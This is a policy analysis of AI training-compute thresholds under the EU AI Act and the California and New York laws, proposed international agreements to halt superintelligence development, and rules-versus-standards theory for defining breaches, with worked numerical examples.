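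### What each threshold triggers

| Law | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and able to produce language, or images or video from text | Keep technical documentation, follow copyright law, summarise the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
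| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and update it yearly, send risk assessments to the state, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two tests as California's | Publish a safety framework |

In both states, developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties.

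The EU duties fall on the *provider*, usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

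New York's law began with different tests. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of computing. It applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. It also covered models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million (JD Supra).

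In March 2026 an amendment replaced these tests with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The change removed an anti-avoidance clause covering distilled models, which California's law does not mention. It also favours developers that spend heavily before they sell much. A company that spends billions of investors' money on training would have met New York's original spending test, but it can stay below California's revenue test for years.

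Still, the revenue test has advantages. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised against using training compute alone, partly because compute does not reflect how widely people use a model. Revenue is a rough measure of use, and few companies would turn away customers to stay under $500 million.

### How small stages add up

The EU threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute to count. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

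A provider must generally count all the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data, even if the data is discarded. Anything the same provider later does to the model, even after release, counts as part of the same model, so the provider can't restart the count by renaming an update. California's total also includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

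A hypothetical company develops a model with 100 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes about two. The table's figure for the last stage is the number of chips multiplied by their running time, top speed and average utilisation.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run on 13 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
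| Generating 5 trillion tokens of private synthetic data | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Training on the best 1 trillion of those tokens | 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Reinforcement learning after release | 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days at 40% of top speed | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

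None of the four stages reaches 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations on its own, but the last one takes the total 4 per cent over that threshold, so the company must notify the Commission. If it had planned all four stages from the start, it should have notified the Commission before the main run began. The EU count works like a cumulative trigger, except that the work it adds up is lawful.

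The Commission does not count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments whose results the provider discards, or the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. It also excludes compute used to train the larger model in distillation. If a developer uses 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a large model and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train a small one that learns from it, the small model stays below the threshold even if it acquires much of the larger one's ability.

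That matters little if the developer also sells the large model, because it then has the duties for that model anyway. But the developer could keep the large model in-house. Under the guidelines, a model is on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product, so the Commission might argue that the Act still covers the large model. The developer could reply that it used the model only for research and development, which the Act exempts.

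The thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses to answer questions, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model work longer on each one, without increasing its training compute.

### When another company modifies the model

The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses adapt existing models, and that small modifications should not bring the full burden.

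The one-third test leaves a gap just below 10<sup>25</sup>. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and another adds 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total is 1.18 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the second company used only 31 per cent of the original amount, so it does not become a provider under the rough test. The first company used less than 10<sup>25</sup>, so it has nothing to notify either. If the second company had added 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>, it would have become the provider and would probably have had to count the original training too, because the guidelines count the compute used to produce any weights a developer reuses.

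If three companies in a row each added 30 per cent to the training compute of the model they received, they would together more than double it without any of them passing one-third. The Commission could still look at how much the model had changed, since the fraction is only an indication. It also says that few modifications currently reach one-third, so this is more a weakness in the rule than a known practice.

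### Measuring near the threshold

AI developers estimate their own training compute, whereas seismologists in the test-ban dispute estimated the yield of the other side's explosions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check the developers' figures.

The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. An honest provider could therefore report 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model that actually used nearly 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The fourth stage in the example above took the total 4 per cent over the threshold, which is well within that margin.

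Providers can also choose whether to estimate training compute from the model's size and training data or from the chips used and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If one method gives 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the other 1.26 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the choice of method decides whether the model appears to pass the threshold. A provider that had made both estimates would struggle to claim that the lower one was accurate to within 30 per cent, but the guidelines do not require both.

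Erben and colleagues recommended requiring both and taking their geometric mean, which would be about 1.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> here. They also suggested letting providers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques, but only if these together used less than 20 per cent of the total. If the limit had applied to each technique separately, a developer could have divided a large omission into many small ones.

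### A presumption and a power to designate

In the EU, passing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP creates only a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider can try to rebut this presumption but must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results. It cannot rely on its own safety measures, because the Commission regards these as managing a risk that still exists. The resulting duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

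Below the compute threshold, the European Commission must show that a model qualifies for designation. *Article 51* of the AI Act lets it designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The legal criteria include the model's size, training data, input and output types, and reach. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one criterion concerns compute. It also argues that a model must pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it, not just be highly capable.

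*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, because of properties other than its training compute, which was about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and under its guidelines, such models can normally generate language, images or video. The guidelines allow exceptions for unusually versatile models, so designation would require showing that ESM3 is one.

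Together, these rules make the exact number less important than it would be under a strict limit. A developer slightly above it may be able to escape the duties, especially as the most advanced models move further ahead, and one slightly below it cannot be sure of avoiding them. The number still decides who must produce the evidence. Threshold-hugging can also delay the duties even when it does not avoid them, because they apply to a model above 10<sup>25</sup> as soon as it meets the condition, but to a designated model only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

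### Do developers stay below the thresholds?

Widespread avoidance would leave many models just below 10<sup>25</sup> and few just above, and this pattern would appear only after developers knew the threshold. There seems to be no published study testing for this, and no documented case of a developer shrinking a training run to stay below a threshold.

The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute. It had identified 33 models at or above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Six of them were between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a range where we would expect few models if developers were avoiding the threshold. However, most of the six were released before the Act entered into force in August 2024, so their developers had less reason to avoid the threshold.

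The estimates are also too imprecise to settle the matter. Where developers do not publish enough information, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. When it tested this method on the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, it got 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the actual figure was 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which implied 8.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, but Epoch AI listed it at 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> because it outperformed an earlier model that had used that much. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they had passed it.

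Some capable models are clearly below 10<sup>25</sup>. MIRI, a research institute that favours a halt to superintelligence development, puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. These are poor examples of threshold-hugging, since both developers could have roughly doubled their training compute and stayed below the threshold. Their low training compute also has ordinary explanations. The compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, smaller models are cheaper to run, and Chinese developers have had to economise because of American chip controls.

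Leading developers have gone well past the thresholds. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10<sup>26</sup>, and estimated its training compute at more than four times that threshold. It projected around 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027. A leading company would lose far more by training a weaker model to stay below the threshold than by publishing a safety framework.

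The incentive to stay below 10<sup>25</sup> is probably strongest for a smaller developer whose next model would be close to that threshold anyway, especially one that releases its models under an open-source licence. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but the exemption ends once a model has systemic risk.

*Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways developers can get more capability while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using more compute when the model answers. The EU's count includes the earlier training behind the first three, although the total may still be below 10<sup>25</sup>, but excludes the fourth. Developers also use all four for commercial reasons, so using them does not show that a developer is avoiding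 the law.

Erben and colleagues warned that any definition of cumulative compute encourages designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose. For example, developers could keep reusing old base models and improving them with little extra compute, though Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025. They suggested investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. That might expose a false declaration, but it would also flag a developer that had found a better training method. To tell lawful avoidance from efficiency, the Commission would need to know why the developer chose that amount of compute, which only the developer's internal plans are likely to show.

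## Breach triggers in proposed AI agreements

The European and American laws let a developer train a model of any size as long as it accepts the duties that follow. An international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI would have to forbid some training outright and specify what happens if a state does it anyway. Governments have not negotiated such an agreement, so the detailed proposals come from researchers.

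The fullest proposed agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. MIRI describes the draft's numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

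### The limits and the reasons for them

| Subject | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| New training runs | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of existing models | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| AI chips kept together or networked | Computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

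MIRI chose to limit training compute, though it would have preferred to limit what models can do. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and afterwards it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how much training compute ASI would need. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

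The main limit, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Part of that margin allows for the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. MIRI expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. By then, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what had taken 3 to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2025, which is roughly the training compute of near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-R1.

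The limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. MIRI thought it was too late to stop people from using these models, but not too late to stop people from modifying them heavily.

The chip limit is meant to make a forbidden run impractically slow on undeclared hardware. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second, and MIRI assumes that training achieves half of that. Sixteen H100s would therefore need

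10<sup>24</sup> / (16 × 0.5 × 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or about 730 days. They would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in just over a week.

MIRI thinks a two-year run would be unprecedented and might be detected, but concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters this small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), explains why: a hundred high-end gaming graphics cards have the computing power of about 33 H100s, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had secretly gathered about 50 gaming cards. The paper covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. It deliberately gives no exact figure, because a slightly smaller cluster can do the same work in slightly more time.

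MIRI cites the Washington treaty and the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as precedents for numerical caps, which it argues prevent disputes over the meaning of words. That is largely true, but the 150-kiloton limit did not prevent a dispute over measurement.

### Staying just below the limits

A state could lawfully hug the threshold by training a model with 9.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but only with its rival's knowledge and consent. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the training code used only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

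This arrangement also gives the United States and China a way to respond to a small breach. Either can withhold approval for a training run, and the draft does not list the permitted grounds for doing so. If China suspected a minor American violation, it could hold up American training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without ending the agreement. In Maass's framework, China would lose very little by retaliating. Either government could also abuse this power to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute.

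Training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP need no approval. MIRI considered models of that size harmless with 2025 algorithms, so training just under the limit gains little unless algorithms improve. This is one reason Article VIII restricts research as well as training. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a run at the limit could after two years match one that had used nine times as much compute at the start.

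MIRI's summary refers to a limit on "total training FLOP", but the articles limit each training run separately, without adding up successive runs on the same model. Several further-training runs just below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could therefore far exceed that limit in total. Inspectors could refuse to approve such runs, but a cumulative count like the EU's would make the rule clear.

The technical body could also propose a lower limit if lawful models became too capable. In an emergency, its director-general could change the limit immediately for 30 days. By contrast, the US Commerce Department took a year to close the gap that Nvidia used for the A800. After 30 days, the change would need approval from the Executive Council, where each member has a veto. A state that trained its models right up to the old limit would have the most to lose from a lower one, and if that state were the United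 States or China, it could block the change.

### Clauses against avoidance

Article V contains two anti-avoidance clauses. Owners can keep small groups of chips outside declared facilities, but they cannot rotate the chips among sites "to defeat monitoring". A state also cannot split up or reassign chips to avoid declaring them or to bring a cluster below the limit. A university that has always owned 16 H100s complies, but one that owns 20 and divides them between two departments to get under the limit does not, even if it has no plans to train anything.

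Under the clauses, whether threshold-hugging is unlawful depends on why the owner has so few chips. That reason is harder to establish than the number of chips. A university, for example, might have divided its chips between two departments because both needed some. The naval powers avoided such questions about motive in 1936 by setting a second tonnage limit.

Article VIII uses both tests. It restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute limits, which again requires evidence of purpose. It also restricts research into distributed training methods that would enable ASI development outside monitored facilities, whatever the researcher intended. The second test is easier to apply, though it could also restrict people who only want to use scattered computers efficiently.

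### Small breaches and the timetable for disputes

Article II presumes that any unauthorised run over the limit was intended to create ASI, even a run of 1.05 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which exceeds the limit by 5 per cent. Unlike the test ban treaty, the draft has no allowance for slight excesses, so even the smallest overrun falls into the most serious category.

The possible responses are more flexible. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend forcible action. It could answer a 5 per cent overrun with a few more inspections, an option the E3 lacked when they considered snapback. But the draft has no cumulative trigger, so the Council would have to decide when several minor breaches amounted to a serious one.

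A party can raise a concern at any time. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Council then orders an inspection, the state must grant access within 24 hours. An inspector could arrive about six days after the complaint if the Council agreed at once.

The next table applies MIRI's assumptions about chip speed to an undeclared run that begins on the day of the complaint.

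| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Progress after six days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 730 days | 0.8% |
| 100 | 117 days | 5% |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 51% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Finished on day two |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Finished on day one |

The process is fast enough to interrupt small clusters but not large ones. A party can request an inspection without waiting for the explanation, but even one day would be too long to wait for the largest clusters. The draft relies on finding these clusters in advance, and MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s.

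Baker and colleagues warn that a small fraction of all AI computing could go undetected at declared data centres because it falls within the margin of measurement error. If a country declared a million H100s and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of their work, the remaining 1 per cent would equal the output of 10,000 chips, enough to reach the limit in little more than a day. A lower limit is safer if inspectors can enforce it, but it makes each percentage point of uncertainty more important.

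Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous evidence. Monitors can ask for clarification, investigate one site more intensively, seek more intrusive access or, in an extreme case, demand that the state turn off its chips during the investigation. Turning off the chips would solve the timing problem at declared sites, but at a high economic cost.

They also suggest partial penalties to deter a state from adding up many ambiguous violations into a significant one. For example, if monitors thought each of five incidents had a 40 per cent chance of being a breach, they could impose 40 per cent of the normal penalty each time. The state would then face the equivalent of two full penalties, although nobody had proved a single breach. But honest states would be penalised too. The test ban showed that about half of all lawful tests at the limit will measure above it, so partial penalties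 would push states to stay some way below a limit they are entitled to reach.

### When the United States or China is accused

The dispute process works best against states that are not on the Executive Council. The Council takes its active decisions by consensus, and the draft does not exclude an accused member from the vote. If the United States accused China of a secret training run, China could block the inspection and presumably also a finding of violation. Iran had less power under the 2015 deal, because a complaint moved to the next stage when a time limit expired, even if Iran objected.

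Reversing the default would address this better than excluding the accused from the vote, which would let the accuser decide alone while the Council has only two members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. An AI agreement could let inspections proceed unless both powers opposed them. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would restrain a government that wanted to use them for harassment or spying.

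Each of the two powers would run its own verification programme, and the technical body would have to give both of them all its information, so neither would depend entirely on the Council. A Chinese veto could therefore leave American officials convinced that China had broken the agreement but without a joint finding to show their allies.

Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" on "credible evidence" of activities aimed at developing ASI in violation of the agreement. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes. They must be necessary and proportionate, and a state should first try measures such as sanctions except in an emergency.

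The "credible evidence" standard leaves discretion to the state that wants to act. Because the draft presumes that a run over the limit was aimed at ASI, an accuser would have to prove only that the run took place and exceeded the limit, not what it was for. However, Article XII also covers a state that "imminently intends" to carry out such activities, and a FLOP count cannot establish intent.

The Council reviews the action afterwards. If the United States or China had taken the action, it could block a finding against itself, just as the accused could have blocked the original complaint. The parties also promise not to retaliate against measured protective actions, but neither nuclear power seems likely to keep that promise after a strike on its own data centres. MIRI acknowledges that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security, but says that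 spelling out the rules should deter violations and reduce misuse.

The draft does not let an injured party respond to a breach by resuming its own training. A party can withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. By contrast, the United States could test a forbidden missile within weeks of leaving the INF Treaty.

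### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that does not need a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and eventually wider hostilities.

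The breach trigger is a "destabilizing" AI project. Hendrycks later suggested thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. He thought such research would take months to produce superintelligence and would be visible to rivals.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this line is unclear, hard to monitor and too close to the danger. AI already speeds up AI research, and its contribution grows gradually, so a state could use salami tactics without taking any step that clearly justified sabotage. Nor would these steps breach an agreement, since none exists. A rival would have to judge from intelligence reports when a programming assistant had become an automated researcher, even though models' abilities surprise their own developers.

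MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that threatening sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't make a credible threat unless it can see when its rival crosses the line, and inspections are supposed to provide that information.

Another critic, Wildeford, notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, adds that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in.

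The threat itself may also be weak. MIRI points out that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and that developers can restore a sabotaged model from an earlier copy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the basic threat is not credible. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even working deterrence might not last, because better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects easier.

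*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers this by saying that it describes a situation that may soon exist and does not advocate attacks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead, so the practical task is to stabilise a threat that states would make anyway. That may be right, but it makes the vague red line more worrying, because if states will threaten sabotage whatever happens, each needs to know what would provoke the other.

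MIRI instead proposed drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Seven months later it built its draft agreement around such limits. A rival can count chips from outside far more easily than it can judge how much research an AI is doing.

### Declared runs and a "significant breach"

Daley's reference case, the hypothetical American-Chinese agreement, is less restrictive than either MIRI's ban or MAIM because it forbids large training runs only when a state hides them. A state that discloses its runs can comply without giving up a more capable model.

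States might still hug the threshold, keeping runs just below it, to protect their secrets from foreign monitors. Daley warns that even limited monitoring data could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, where a country is short of computing power and which sites support military work. The incentive to stay below the threshold grows with how much monitors can infer.

A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access when the evidence suggested a violation. Defining a "significant breach" in advance would improve on the Iran deal, which left that judgement to each complaining state.

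The definition would be hard to negotiate. Daley asks, among other things, what size of undeclared run monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly, and how they should add up a run spread across several firms. Scientists can narrow the range of answers, but negotiators would have to choose among them. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Neither side derived its number from seismology, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

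Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly keep demanding more certainty. Each demand would require more intrusive monitoring, which would make the other side more afraid of spying and lead it to offer less information. Daley proposes that both countries test monitoring methods together before committing to positions. The choice would still be political, but opponents would find it harder to present a theoretical way of cheating as proof that the agreement could never work.

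The reference case also depends on both governments valuing warning more than surprise. Daley accepts that a state would have little reason to join if it expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. For other states, joining might be a first step. MIRI's own plan includes a stage in which the United States and China notify each other of major training runs before they agree to ban any.

### Pledges that depend on the other side

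Official talks have been more modest. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress reported that Scott Bessent was due to lead the American side in an AI dialogue with China, although another report denied that it would take place. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel".

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the US-China dialogue as an arms control negotiation. It responds to Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". If the two sides accepted different limits, they would also have to agree which Chinese breaches would release the United States from which of its promises.

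A state could begin with unilateral restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, but notes that stronger mechanisms may be available if several countries act together. One such mechanism is a reciprocal pledge, though a state can also use a clause that releases it when another party breaches as a way to leave the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, while alleging that the United States had not complied.

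*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), is the most developed recent analysis of a reciprocal pause. It models two countries that stop advancing their best AI while continuing safety research. If one finds that the other has secretly resumed, it restarts its own programme. In the model, the pause holds only if monitoring is good enough to deter a secret advance and costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

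In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind when the pause begins and would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. But the pause allows both countries to keep adding chips. After two years, the same work would take 5.74 months, so the leader would have less than half as long to discover it and respond. Cooperation stops being worthwhile once the secret work would take less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

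Gan's assumptions about costs and benefits strongly affect how long cooperation lasts. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start. If both countries also carry out matching, verified safety research, cooperation lasts 25.5 months instead of the original 18.9. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible and matters for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as the 31.8 months Gan finds with halved monitoring costs.

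A trigger that gives both sides time to respond at the start of a pause may therefore be too slow two years later, even if neither has broken a rule. The growing chip stockpile is like state A's warehouse of missile parts in the earlier example. Article VI of the MIRI draft would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production to prevent such stockpiling, but only if the United States and China both agreed.

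## Fixed limits compared with discretionary standards for declaring breach

The AI proposals differ on what counts as a breach. The MIRI draft treats any unapproved training run above a fixed limit as a violation, while Daley's reference case applies a test of whether a breach is "significant". Legal scholars have long studied the same choice in domestic law, but arms control mostly lacks the courts that settle disputes there.

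### Deciding before or after the event

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 mph is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. The distinction doesn't depend on how detailed the law is. The EU's instructions for counting training compute are long and intricate, but they are still a rule because officials wrote them in advance.

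A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone has to work out the right number first, but it takes less work to apply. Under a standard, everyone covered has to guess how a judge will apply it, and the judge has to think through each case afresh. The extra work of writing a rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same question comes up often. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires, which also favours rules.

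Drafters of an arms agreement choose between a number and a standard twice, once for the limit and once for the breach trigger. The limit governs conduct that recurs constantly, such as building missiles or doing large training runs, so a number is better by Kaplow's reasoning. The parties might declare a breach only once or twice in a treaty's life, in circumstances nobody foresaw, which makes a standard more attractive for the trigger. The Iran deal set its limits in kilograms and percentages but used "significant non-performance" as the trigger for snapback.

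The comparison with domestic law is weakest on who decides whether there was a breach. A driver accused of unreasonable speed expects a judge with no stake in the result, but when a state is accused of significant non-performance, the judge is usually its accuser, or a council that includes both the accuser and the state's allies.

### How uncertainty changes conduct

People often assume that a vague law deters less than a clear one. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that it can also deter too much. In their model a person chooses how far to go, *x*. Going further brings a benefit *B*(*x*) and does expected harm *L*(*x*) to others. The person does not know where a court will draw the line, only the probability *F*(*x*) that it will draw it below *x*. If anyone found liable pays for all the harm, the expected result is

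*B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*) *L*(*x*).

Let *x*<sub>0</sub> be the best level for society, where a little more benefit just equals a little more harm. At that point, the gain from going slightly further is

[1 − *F*(*x*<sub>0</sub>)] *L*′(*x*<sub>0</sub>) − *F*′(*x*<sub>0</sub>) *L*(*x*<sub>0</sub>),

where the dashes mean rates of change. The first term is positive and pushes people to go too far, because they may escape paying for the extra harm. The second works the other way, since each step back makes a finding of liability less likely. If the second term is larger, people stay further from the line than society would want.

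This can happen even if courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict, and risk aversion strengthens the caution. That is a problem for arms control, because a vague standard will restrain a nervous government more than a bold one, which is usually the greater worry.

The result also depends on the penalty for a very small violation. If violators pay only for the harm beyond the legal limit, the penalty starts at zero, the second term disappears, and uncertainty only leads people to go too far.

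### A worked example

Suppose a state can take any amount *x*, from 0 to 2, of something a treaty restricts, and gains *x* from it. If its rival punishes it, the state keeps what it took but loses 3, however large the breach. It chooses *x* once, knows all the probabilities and cares only about the average result.

First, the treaty draws a line at 1, everyone can see whether the state has crossed it, and the rival punishes 90 per cent of breaches. Stopping at the line gives the state 1. If it breaches at all, it may as well take everything, because the penalty does not grow. That gives

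2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7,

so the state stops at exactly 1. This is threshold-hugging.

Now replace the line with a standard. The chance of a breach finding is zero up to 0.5, rises evenly to certainty at 1.5 and stays there. Between those points it is *x* − 0.5. If the rival acts on 90 per cent of findings, the state can expect

*x* − 0.9 × 3 × (*x* − 0.5) = 1.35 − 1.7*x*,

which falls as *x* rises, so the state goes no further than 0.5. If the rival acts on only 20 per cent of findings, the sum becomes

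*x* − 0.2 × 3 × (*x* − 0.5) = 0.3 + 0.4*x*,

which rises with *x*. Beyond 1.5 the expected penalty is fixed at 0.6, so the state takes 2 and keeps 1.4 on average.

| Amount taken | Line, 90% enforced | Line, 20% enforced | Standard, 90% enforced | Standard, 20% enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.0 | −0.35 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | −1.2 | 0.9 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
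| 2.0 | −0.7 | **1.4** | −0.7 | **1.4** |

The bold figures mark the state's best choice. With firm enforcement, the state takes half as much under the standard as under the line. If enforcement weakens enough, the state respects neither, and it stops respecting the standard first. It respects the line as long as the rival punishes more than a third of breaches, since 2 − 3 × ⅓ = 1, but it respects the standard only if the rival acts on more than half of findings.

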